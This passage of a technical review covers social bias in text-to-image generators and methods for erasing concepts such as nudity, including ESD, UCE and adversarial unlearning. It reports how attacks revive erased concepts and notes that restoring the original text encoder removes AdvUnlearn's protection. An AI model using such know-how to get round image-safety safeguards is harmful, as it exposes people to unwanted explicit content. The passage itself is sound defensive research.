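*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well users can avoid a stereotype by stating what they want. It covers 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral, a stereotype and an anti-stereotype prompt. In one scene, the neutral prompt describes a person sprinting on a track, the stereotype prompt asks for a Black person, and the anti-stereotype prompt asks for a white person. The stereotypes come from two collections of sentence pairs built to test language models. The generator Qwen-Image made three pictures from each prompt, and a vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the stereotypical attribute, the opposite one or neither.

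With neutral prompts, 52.5% of the pictures showed the stereotype and 5.4% showed the opposite. Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept those in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so these rates don't apply to ordinary prompts. By the main judge's scores, only about a third of the original scenes leaned that way. Some of the selected scenes may have done so by chance, so the researchers made new pictures for a sample of 300. Of these scenes, 61% leaned towards the stereotype in the new pictures, compared with 9% of 300 rejected scenes.

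Requests for the stereotype succeeded 72% of the time and requests for the opposite 48% of the time. In scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, the rates were 97% and 54%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because if the generator already draws every mover as a man, a request for a male mover changes nothing. The success rate of requests for the opposite was about 53% whether one, two or three of the neutral pictures had shown the stereotype.

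The failed requests are better evidence that stereotypes override instructions. In scenes with the strongest defaults, 31% of the pictures for anti-stereotype prompts showed the stereotype instead, compared with 2.8% in scenes without a default. For Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 48% and 4%. Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture when asked for a woman mover.

*BiasIG* also includes explicit requests. Its 47,040 prompts cover 179 professions, 12 pairs of opposite characteristics and 11 kinds of social relations. All eight models had trouble with prompts about two people. They failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife but could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife. Naming one attribute can also change another, so a user who adds a word to correct one imbalance may create a new one. When SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, drew tennis players,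 51% were women, but the share fell to 22% when the prompt specified South Asian players.

Luo and colleagues also tried to separate two causes of bias by comparing prompts such as "a rich person" and "a poor person". If a generator draws too many white people for both, they call the pattern ignorance and attribute it to a lack of data on other groups. If it draws too many white people as rich and too few as poor, they call it discrimination. On a scale from 0 for ignorance to 100 for discrimination, all eight models scored between 62 and 66. Luo and colleagues argue that adding more pictures of under-represented groups wouldn't be enough, because the models have also learned to link those groups with disadvantage.

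### Changes of scene, wording and format

The setting in a prompt may affect how strongly an image generator stereotypes an occupation, even though a nurse in a park has the same job as a nurse in a hospital. Kolli and colleagues tested 92 occupations with no setting, in related settings and in unrelated ones. They generated 66,240 pictures with four models and used GPT-5-mini, a language model that can process images, to label clothing, objects and people's apparent characteristics. Dancers were women in at least 98% of the pictures from every model, and mechanics were men in at least 94%. The rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points across the three conditions.

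Whether bias intensity rose or fell depended on how the researchers combined the occupations. When they pooled all occupations, it rose from 0.452 with no setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When they scored each occupation separately and averaged the results, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. They conclude that these settings pull different occupations towards a shared default without strengthening the stereotype of any one occupation.

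Kolli and colleagues also report that 93.3% of the associations between occupations and labels were stable when they reworded the prompts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted an association as stable if a statistical test found no significant difference. The average label appeared in only 1.2% of pictures, and such tests rarely detect changes in something that rare. Camera labels, such as how closely a picture frames its subject, appeared in 23.5% of pictures, and only 64.9% of their associations counted as stable.

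Gupta and Brown reached the opposite conclusion about wording. They used five phrasings for each of 20 occupations and calculated how much the share of men varied between phrasings. The standard deviation rose from 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3. But they made only 20 pictures per phrasing. If an occupation's true share were 50% under every phrasing, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points:

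$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11 .$$

Chance has less effect when nearly all the pictures show one gender. Pictures of occupations held mostly by women were more mixed, which may be why those occupations seemed more sensitive to wording. Chance doesn't explain the increase between the two versions as easily, because both versions' pictures were on average about equally far from an even gender split.

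How often a model produces stereotypes also depends on the image format. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used 140 prompts from BBG, an existing test of bias in text generation. Each prompt describes two people without specifying which of them has a particular trait, and the researchers checked by hand whether the images gave it to the stereotyped person. Four commercial models did so in 26% of photos, 36% of storyboards and 44% of comics. Comics contain dialogue and a sequence of events, which can make explicit a stereotype that a photo would only imply. The rate was also about 7 percentage points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones.

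Two open models in the same study, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, produced almost no biased pictures, mainly because they didn't follow the prompts well enough to show who had the trait. A low score on this kind of test can therefore mean the model failed to draw the scene, just as garbled pictures can pass a safety classifier.

### Disability

*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) presents INCLUDE-BENCH, a benchmark for pictures of disabled people. Its 352 prompts use words such as "disabled", "deaf" and "mobility impaired", alone or with a place, an activity or another characteristic. The researchers made 20 pictures per prompt with each of 17 models, for a total of 119,680. As a reference, they used pictures that the same models made from prompts that mentioned no disability. For each combination of age, gender and race, they divided its share of the disability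 pictures by its share of the reference pictures.

Older white women appeared 19.6 times as often in pictures of mobility-impaired people as in the reference pictures, and young white women 0.22 times as often. Such ratios can look dramatic when a group is rare in the reference pictures. If older white women made up 1% of those, they would make up about 20% of the pictures of mobility-impaired people. Disability also becomes more common with age, so a realistic set of pictures would show some increase in older women. The ratios don't separate this expected increase from the generators' exaggeration.

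The evidence on wheelchairs is more direct. Lichtenberg and colleagues sorted all the pictures into ten clusters by visual similarity, and "wheelchair" was the most common caption word in two of them. About three-quarters of the pictures from prompts with "disabled" or "mobility impaired" were in those two clusters, although many disabled people don't use a wheelchair.

Standard measures of quality may encourage the wheelchair stereotype. The wheelchair clusters had the highest CLIP scores, 0.22 and 0.24, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the others, so a developer who selects a model by its CLIP score would favour the stereotype. Avoiding stereotypes is also difficult because a picture of a deaf person with no visible sign of deafness may look as though it does not match the prompt. Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive disabilities because they are harder to see.

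They also used CLIP to compare the pictures with words for warmth and competence, and pictures of mobility-impaired people ranked among the lowest on both. CLIP learned from captioned images that contain the same stereotypes, so these scores could reflect CLIP's associations as much as the pictures themselves. No disabled people assessed the results, but the researchers plan to involve them in future work.

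### Are newer models fairer?

Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on ten occupations held mostly by men and ten they classed as historically female. *T2ISafety* tested the same generations, and *BiasIG* tested two of them.

| Measure | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in pictures of occupations (Gupta and Brown) | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
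| Average distance from an even split, in points (Gupta and Brown) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Average shortfall of women against the US workforce, in points (Gupta and Brown) | 27.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Gender imbalance, 0 to 1 (*T2ISafety*) | 0.002 | 0.162 | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| Race imbalance, 0 to 1 (*T2ISafety*) | 0.286 | 0.366 | 0.288 | 0.204 |
| Overall score, higher is better (*BiasIG*) | 86.6 | not tested | 89.3 | not tested |

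Stable Diffusion 3's shortfall of women was about 7 points smaller than version 1.5's when measured against the US workforce, but no smaller when measured against an even split. The newer model drew more women as teachers and social workers, which brought it closer to the workforce, but it drew every programmer, firefighter and construction worker as a man. Its pictures of pilots were 98% men, compared with 80–88% in earlier versions, which Gupta and Brown call a notable regression. However, men make up 91% of US pilots, so the new figure is about as close to the workforce as the old ones were.

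The benchmarks also give conflicting results for SDXL, which was the most skewed of the four in Gupta and Brown's tests but scored better than version 1.5 in *BiasIG*. Both results can be correct because the *BiasIG* score includes age and race and uses many prompts that aren't about occupations. Neither result supports a general claim that models become fairer with each generation. Speeding up a model may also make it more biased, as three faster versions of SDXL scored between 85.8 and 87.8 in *BiasIG*, below the original's 89.3.

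The problem persists in later generators. Dai and colleagues had a vision-language model rate how strongly neutral pictures showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, compared with 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3. They chose the scenes based on Qwen-Image's stereotypes, so the scores mainly show that other models share those stereotypes.

### Can a classifier read gender or race from a picture?

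All of these results depend on how accurately the images are labelled. For *BiasIG*, Luo and colleagues compared several classifiers with human annotators on 1,000 generated pictures. CLIP agreed with the annotators on 87% of sex labels, 71% of race labels and 38% of age labels. A model the researchers trained on about 195,000 labelled faces reached 100%, 99% and 95%. The errors of a classifier not trained for this task can easily be larger than the differences between the image generators being compared.

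A benchmark can agree with human annotators and still use unsound categories. *T2ISafety* treats Latino as one of five racial groups, while *BiasIG* leaves it out because Latino people vary widely in appearance. Both benchmarks include only two genders. Dai and colleagues found that pictures rarely show socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation or nationality clearly. Their judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures in these categories, so a low rate of stereotypes there is weak evidence about the model.

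The measured gender balance of generated images may depend heavily on how they are labelled. Gupta and Brown found that 60% of the nurses in SDXL's pictures were women, while Kolli and colleagues found 99%. The two studies used different prompts and different classifiers. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program trained mainly on real photographs, and note that its accuracy may vary with image resolution. Kolli and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and acknowledge that it may have its own assumptions about occupations, so it could label someone a woman partly because the person is dressed as a nurse.

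Neither paper's checks settle the question. In Gupta and Brown's study, one author reviewed 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but the study covers 20 occupations, so only two or three of those pictures would be of nurses. Kolli and colleagues compared their labels with those of three annotators on 1,200 pictures and found strong agreement, but those pictures covered only 10 of the 92 occupations.

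Gupta and Brown argue that classifier errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the overall majority of men. Given the nurse figures, errors of that size may be possible for some occupations. Men dominate pictures of jobs such as mechanic, carpenter, programmer and firefighter across the papers. Gupta and Brown also report men in 57.6% of the pictures of historically female occupations, a more surprising result that needs confirmation with a second classifier.

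## Erased Stable Diffusion and related ways of removing a concept

Training a new image generator on filtered images takes a lot of computing and only partly stops it from drawing nudity. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took about 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without explicit images, yet it produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on a test where version 1.4 produced 796. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures and proposes a method that takes less computing, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD trains the finished model for another 1,000 short steps and needs only the name of the unwanted concept. It reduced the count on the same test to 134.

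*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples. Unlearning suits a person who wants their own photographs removed from a model, but it works poorly for nudity, because a generator learns what nudity looks like from a large and unknown part of its training data. Erasure methods change what the model draws, regardless of which training examples the concept came from.

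### How ESD works

ESD reverses the direction that classifier-free guidance follows and trains the result into the weights. The training target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of the concept's name, such as "nudity", and $\theta^*$ are the original model's frozen weights. The first term is the noise predicted without a prompt. The bracket is the concept's direction, the change that the name makes to the predicted noise. The strength $\eta$ sets how far the target moves in the opposite direction. This is the ordinary guidance formula with the scale $\alpha$ set to $-\eta$.

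A second copy of the model, with weights $\theta$, learns to give this target as its prediction whenever the prompt is $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2\right].$$

Each training step runs as follows.

1. The trained copy starts from random noise and partly denoises it with the prompt $c$, which gives a half-finished latent image $z_t$.
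2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with $c$ and once without a prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The trained copy makes its own prediction for $c$, and the program adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the target.

Ordinary training adds known noise to an existing image, but ESD needs neither the image nor the known noise. The copy being trained supplies the half-finished picture, and the frozen copy supplies the answer to learn. The original model can already draw the concept, so its predictions contain the information needed to avoid it.

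Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a statement about probabilities. They want a model that produces an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates $x$ with the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x) = P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $x$ removes $P(c)$, which doesn't depend on the image, and leaves

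$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x) = \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right].$$

Each gradient, or score, points towards more probable images. A noise predictor estimates the score of a noisy image, up to a negative factor that depends only on the timestep. This factor is the same in every term, so replacing the scores with noise predictions gives the ESD target.

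The derivation motivates the method more than it guarantees the result. It describes everything the new model draws, but the loss only trains the model's response to the prompt $c$. The effect on other prompts, including synonyms and requests for unrelated pictures, depends on how the change spreads through weights that all prompts share.

The subtraction also acts more strongly than a small $\eta$ suggests. Call the concept's direction $d$, and suppose that training succeeds perfectly and leaves the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$, unchanged. The erased model's prediction for $c$ is then $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \eta d$. At generation time the program applies ordinary guidance on top of this, which gives

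$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \alpha\eta d .$$

With the usual guidance scale of 7.5 and $\eta = 1$, the erased model moves away from the concept as strongly as the original moved towards it. Moving away from nudity doesn't specify what to generate instead, so the result may be odd. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for this, reporting that it tends to map the erased concept to completely unrelated content. A variant called Safe self-Distillation Diffusion avoids the subtraction and trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

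### Which layers to train

A developer using ESD has to choose which weights to train. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. ESD-u trains the rest of the noise predictor, including the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another.

To see what each kind of layer does, Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers contributed whether or not it did.

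This suggests using ESD-x for artists' styles. When the researchers erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles changed little. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in the manner of other painters. ESD-u suits nudity better, because a generator can produce nudity from a prompt that never mentions it, and an edit tied to the word would miss those cases. In the researchers' tests, ESD-u removed nudity best. They also use it for objects. Srivatsan and colleagues make the same division in their method, STEREO.

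*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) agrees that Stable Diffusion 1.4 tends to produce harmful images, but disputes that removing nudity necessarily requires training outside the cross-attention layers. It speculates that the weakness lies in ESD's target, since several other methods that steer away from nudity also struggled to reduce it beyond a certain point. If so, training the cross-attention layers with a better target could remove nudity as effectively as ESD-u, with less effect on unrelated images.

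### Replacing the concept with an anchor

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods into three families: further training, direct calculation of new weights, and changes to the generation process. ESD belongs to the first family, as does the method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023). Unlike ESD, that method specifies what the model should draw in place of the erased concept.

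The developer chooses an anchor concept, usually a broader category that includes the target. "Cat" can replace Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous animal, and "painting" can replace Van Gogh. The aim is for the pictures made from target prompts to follow the same distribution as those made from anchor prompts, and Kumari and colleagues measure the gap with the KL divergence. In practice, training minimises

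$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\lVert \text{sg}\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,a)\right) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert\right].$$

The embeddings $a$ and $c$ come from paired prompts such as "photo of a cat" and "photo of a Grumpy Cat", and the weight $w_t$ depends on the timestep. The stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}$ treats the anchor prediction as fixed during each update of the model's weights, so training moves the prediction for Grumpy Cat towards the prediction for a cat.

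Kumari and colleagues' method trains on images generated by the original model. They generate 1,000 images from 200 anchor prompts and add noise to them to get $z_t$. They also train on the anchor images with the ordinary loss, because "Grumpy Cat" includes the word "cat" and erasing it could otherwise make the model worse at generating other cats. Erasing a concept takes about five minutes.

They tried two other objectives. One trains the model in the usual way on the prompt for Grumpy Cat paired with a picture of a random cat. It worked more slowly and did more harm to similar concepts. The other makes the model worse at predicting noise in pictures of the target, and it also damaged similar concepts.

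The choice of layers to train also mattered here. Training only the text embedding removed the concept when the user spelled its name correctly, but a small spelling mistake brought it back, so a user could bypass the erasure by accident. Training the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers removed the concept more reliably.

### Calculating new weights directly

The cross-attention layers turn a prompt's embedding into keys and values by multiplying it by a matrix. Because this step is linear, a developer can calculate the edited matrix with one formula instead of training it. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this with a method known as UCE. They look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

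$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

The set $E$ contains the embeddings of the concepts to edit, and $P$ those of the concepts to preserve. $W^{\text{old}}$ is the original matrix. The first sum asks $W$ to turn each edited concept into a chosen output $v_i^*$, and the second asks it to leave the preserved concepts alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives

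$$W = \left(\sum_{c_i\in E} v_i^*c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j\in P} W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{c_i\in E} c_ic_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

To erase an artist, the developer sets $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of a general word such as "art". The artist's name then produces the keys and values that "art" used to produce. To erase nudity, the developer uses the empty prompt instead of "art". Other choices of $v_i^*$ let the same formula adjust stereotypes. The calculation takes less than a minute, and in experiments it erased about 100 artists at once before picture quality broke down.

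The formula works only if the second bracket is invertible, so $E$ and $P$ together must contain at least as many linearly independent embeddings as each embedding has entries. Adding a penalty on the overall change to $W$ removes this requirement. *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes this penalty in its version of UCE's objective and applies the formula repeatedly, aiming for a final matrix with many zeros.

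UCE changes the output for the embeddings on its list. Another phrase for the same concept can keep much of its old output if its embedding overlaps only slightly with the listed ones. RECE (Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure) tries to fix this. According to Srivatsan and colleagues, it calculates embeddings that can still bring the concept back and then aligns them with harmless concepts. This repeats the closed-form edit for embeddings that the earlier edit missed.

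According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), Mass Concept Erasure (MACE) trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the model without retraining all of it. MACE then merges the adapters into one model with a closed-form calculation, which allows it to erase up to 100 concepts together. It requires much more computation than UCE because it trains an adapter for each concept.

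### Steering during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a term to the guidance formula. In simplified form,

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{user}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right] - \beta\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{avoid}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

The embedding $c_{\text{user}}$ comes from the user's prompt, and $c_{\text{avoid}}$ comes from a fixed description of unwanted content. $\beta$ controls how strongly the last term steers away from that content. A simpler technique, which many users of Stable Diffusion already know, is a negative prompt. It replaces the empty prompt in ordinary guidance with a description of what to avoid.

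Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) does the same kind of subtraction during training that Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) does when producing an image, so the erased model needs no extra term at generation time. SLD has to compute a third noise prediction at every step, but an operator, or anyone who downloads the weights, can adjust or switch off its steering without changing the model.

### Results on plain prompts

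Much of the evidence on nudity comes from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts from the developers of SLD. Many of the prompts contain no explicit term. The full set, with one picture per prompt, produced the counts of 796 pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (about 17% of prompts), 417 for version 2.0 (about 9%) and 134 for ESD-u (about 3%).

Srivatsan and colleagues used a harder set of prompts, the 95 I2P prompts with a nudity percentage above 50%. They ran each erased model on these prompts without any attack and counted the images that NudeNet flagged.

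| Model | Pictures flagged | Equivalent number out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no erasure | 74.73% | 71 |
| UCE | 20.0% | 19 |
| MACE | 6.31% | 6 |
| RECE | 4.21% | 4 |
| ESD | 3.15% | 3 |
| Ablating Concepts | 1.05% | 1 |

ESD removed nearly all of the nudity that NudeNet could find. The order of the last four methods means little, because ESD and Ablating Concepts differ by two pictures. NudeNet flagged three of ESD's 95 pictures, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 1% to 9%. NudeNet's errors add further uncertainty.

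UCE's rate is high enough that the difference is real. The reason may be that its edit covers a short list of embeddings, while many I2P prompts lead to nudity without naming it. RECE starts from the same kind of edit and adds the embeddings that still produce nudity after the edit. Its rate is about a fifth of UCE's, which fits this explanation, though one small test can't confirm it.

Objects were harder to remove. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to make ten models, each meant to erase one kind of object, and generated 500 pictures per object. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of the pictures, down from 78.2% before erasure. Recognition fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for the French horn, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for the church, where ESD had removed distinctive parts such as the crosses and left the buildings. The edits also made the models somewhat worse at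 drawing the other nine objects.

A larger $\eta$ erases more. For nudity, the share of cases removed rose from 83% at $\eta = 1$ to 88% at $\eta = 3$ and 92% at $\eta = 10$, but damage to unrelated objects also grew.

For styles, the researchers asked 13 people to compare pictures with five real works by an artist and rate from 1 to 5 how likely the same artist was to have made the pictures. The test covered five modern artists and artistic subjects that Stable Diffusion users had reportedly imitated.

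| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Imitation by Stable Diffusion | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| After a negative prompt with the artist's name | 2.22 |
| After SLD | 2.00 |
| After ESD-x | 1.12 |

ESD's pictures were rated close to the lowest possible score, and the gap between ESD and the two steering methods is wide enough to take seriously despite the small number of participants. The study shows only that the pictures stopped looking like the artist's work. The ratings don't measure quality, because an ordinary painting and a bad one can both get a 1.

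### Who these methods protect against

Srivatsan and colleagues define plain erasure as stopping a model from generating a concept when the prompt names it or simply paraphrases it, such as "a person without clothes" for nudity. The methods above do this well. A user who types the concept's name into an erased model will usually get something else, even after downloading the weights and removing every filter.

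Erasure can also protect people who never asked for the concept. Many I2P prompts don't mention nudity, so ESD-u's result on the full set suggests that it prevents some accidental nudity as well as nudity that users request. The protection covers only the erased concept, so a model with nudity erased may still produce an unexpected picture of a wound. The developer would have to anticipate and erase wounds separately.

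Tests with plain prompts don't measure how well the edit resists people who search for ways around it. Attacks have since shown that users can circumvent ESD, although Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that this wasn't possible even with access to the weights.

### ESD in papers from 2026

In 2026, researchers use ESD mainly as a baseline for newer methods. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) studies concepts erased one after another and compares its method with ESD-x, Ablating Concepts and UCE. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also includes ESD among its baselines. Outperforming ESD is a modest achievement because the method is three years old.

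Papers also don't always train the ESD baseline the same way. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while the paper on continual erasure uses 200 steps per concept at $10^{-4}$. Results reported for "ESD" can therefore differ between papers without any error.

Other methods also build on the ESD loss. The first stage of STEREO uses a similar objective, and AdvUnlearn combines the ESD loss with a second term that protects other concepts, according to Xie and colleagues. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards a picture, instead of the noise. Kumar and colleagues found the original ESD procedure incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adapted loss that applies the same subtraction to velocities and adds a penalty on attention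 from the picture to the concept's words.

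## Adversarial unlearning

Plain erasure changes how a model responds to a concept's name and similar wording, but it usually leaves much of what the model learned about the concept intact. Other inputs can still make the model generate the concept, and a deliberate attacker looks for those inputs.

In the tests that Srivatsan and colleagues designed for STEREO, the ESD model produced nudity for 3.15% of plain prompts. Under three attacks, the rate rose to 36%, 43% and 86%, according to a comparison in *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) that uses the same set-up. Other plain methods did little better. Under the most effective attack on each, MACE's rate rose from 6% to 66% and UCE's from 20% to 71%.

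Adversarial unlearning erases a concept from a model while searching, as an attacker would, for inputs that bring the concept back. It then trains the model against those inputs. The idea comes from image classification, where developers make a classifier more reliable by training it on images altered to fool it.

### A search inside the training

AdvUnlearn comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. It places one optimisation problem inside another:

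$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,\hat{c}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r\in R}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,r)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat{c} = \underset{c'\in N(c)}{\arg\min}\;\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c') .$$

The second line is the inner search. It finds $\hat{c}$, the input with the lowest attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ in $N(c)$, a set of inputs close to the concept's name $c$. The loss is low when an input makes the current model respond as the original model did to the concept, so $\hat{c}$ is the input that best restores the concept.

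The first line is the outer update, which changes the trained weights $\theta$. Its first term is the ESD loss, computed for $\hat{c}$ instead of the concept's name. The second term helps preserve the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. For prompts $r$ from a retention set $R$, it penalises any difference between the current model's predictions and those of the original model, whose weights are $\theta^*$. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of this penalty.

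The program alternates between the two problems for 1,000 rounds. It has to search again each round because each update may fix one weakness and create another.

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on nudity. They measured robustness with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that has access to the model's weights.

| Version | Weights trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 100% | 16.70 |
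| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with the search, no retention term | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding the search to ESD cut the attack's success by about 30 percentage points but made ordinary pictures much worse. The retention term restored most of the quality but removed most of the added robustness. Only training the text encoder instead of the U-Net produced a large gain in robustness with a moderate loss of quality.

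An attack rate means little without a measure of image quality, as the fifth row shows. ESD applied to the text encoder resists the attack best, but its FID of 59 indicates that it badly damaged the model's harmless pictures. In a more extreme case from the same study, the attack succeeded against the erasure method EraseDiff only 2.11% of the time, but the model drew much the same picture whatever the prompt.

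The retention set also has to be chosen carefully. It contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an object, and Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove any that might lead to nudity. With an unfiltered set of the same size, attack success was 38%, compared with 21% for the filtered set. This makes sense because the retention term trains the model to keep its old behaviour on every prompt in the set, including any that used to produce nudity.

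The weight $\gamma$ controls the trade-off between the two goals. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also increased attack success from 13% to 37%. The researchers chose 0.3 when erasing nudity.

### Why train the text encoder?

Every typed prompt passes through the text encoder before it affects the picture. The encoder has fewer weights than the U-Net, so its training converges faster. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research that traced much of a generator's control over visual content to the encoder.

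AdvUnlearn worked even better for styles and objects. For Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded 36% of the time against ESD and 2% against AdvUnlearn. For churches, the rates were 60% and 6%. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for these concepts, but erasing nudity required training many more layers.

A developer can also move the trained encoder into another generator with the same type of encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and installed it in three related models without further training.

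| Model | Attack success, original encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |

The transfer worked well for version 1.5, which is similar to 1.4. It worked much worse for Protogen and DreamShaper, which differ more from 1.4, and their FIDs rose by about 4 points. A company that runs many variants of one model could still save a lot of work this way, but it would have to test each variant.

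The ease of replacing an encoder is also a weakness. The U-Net keeps its original weights, so anyone who downloads the model can undo the protection by putting the original encoder back.

AdvUnlearn reduces image quality more when erasing some concepts than others. Erasing nudity lowered the CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.290, while erasing Van Gogh's style lowered it only to 0.308 and barely changed the FID.

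Training is slow because the program takes 30 search steps before each update. A round took 78.57 seconds on a single RTX A6000 graphics card, so 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours. A faster variant takes one search step per round and would finish in under three and a half hours, but attacks on the resulting model succeeded 29% of the time instead of 21%. The developer only has to do this training once, and the trained model generates pictures as quickly as before.

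### Cheaper searches and different targets

Researchers have since changed nearly every part of this design. RACE, from Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, reduces the cost of the search. Searching across the whole denoising process is slow, but Kim and colleagues found that a search at a single timestep can already revive an erased concept. RACE therefore picks one timestep per training round and takes several search steps there. The result is a small change $\delta$ to the concept's embedding, which goes into the ESD loss:

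$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RACE}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c+\delta) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2 .$$

The target is the same as in ESD and uses the unchanged embedding $c$, so the model learns to treat every embedding near $c$ as it would treat $c$. Using $c+\delta$ throughout the loss instead made the pictures worse, raising the FID from 25.16 to 33.12. Kim and colleagues report that, for nudity, RACE lowered the success rate of the leading attack with access to the weights by 30 percentage points.

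According to Zhang and colleagues, Receler, a method from 2023, adds small modules to the U-Net and trains them adversarially. The U-Net's own weights do not change.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that erasure fails partly because of what the model learns to avoid, and not only because of how adversarial inputs are searched for. They found that ESD had greatly shifted the model's noise predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but had hardly changed those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The word a developer chooses may lie at the edge of the concept, so erasing it leaves the rest intact. AEGIS searches for an embedding nearer the concept's centre and steers the model away from it, while also searching for inputs that revive the concept.

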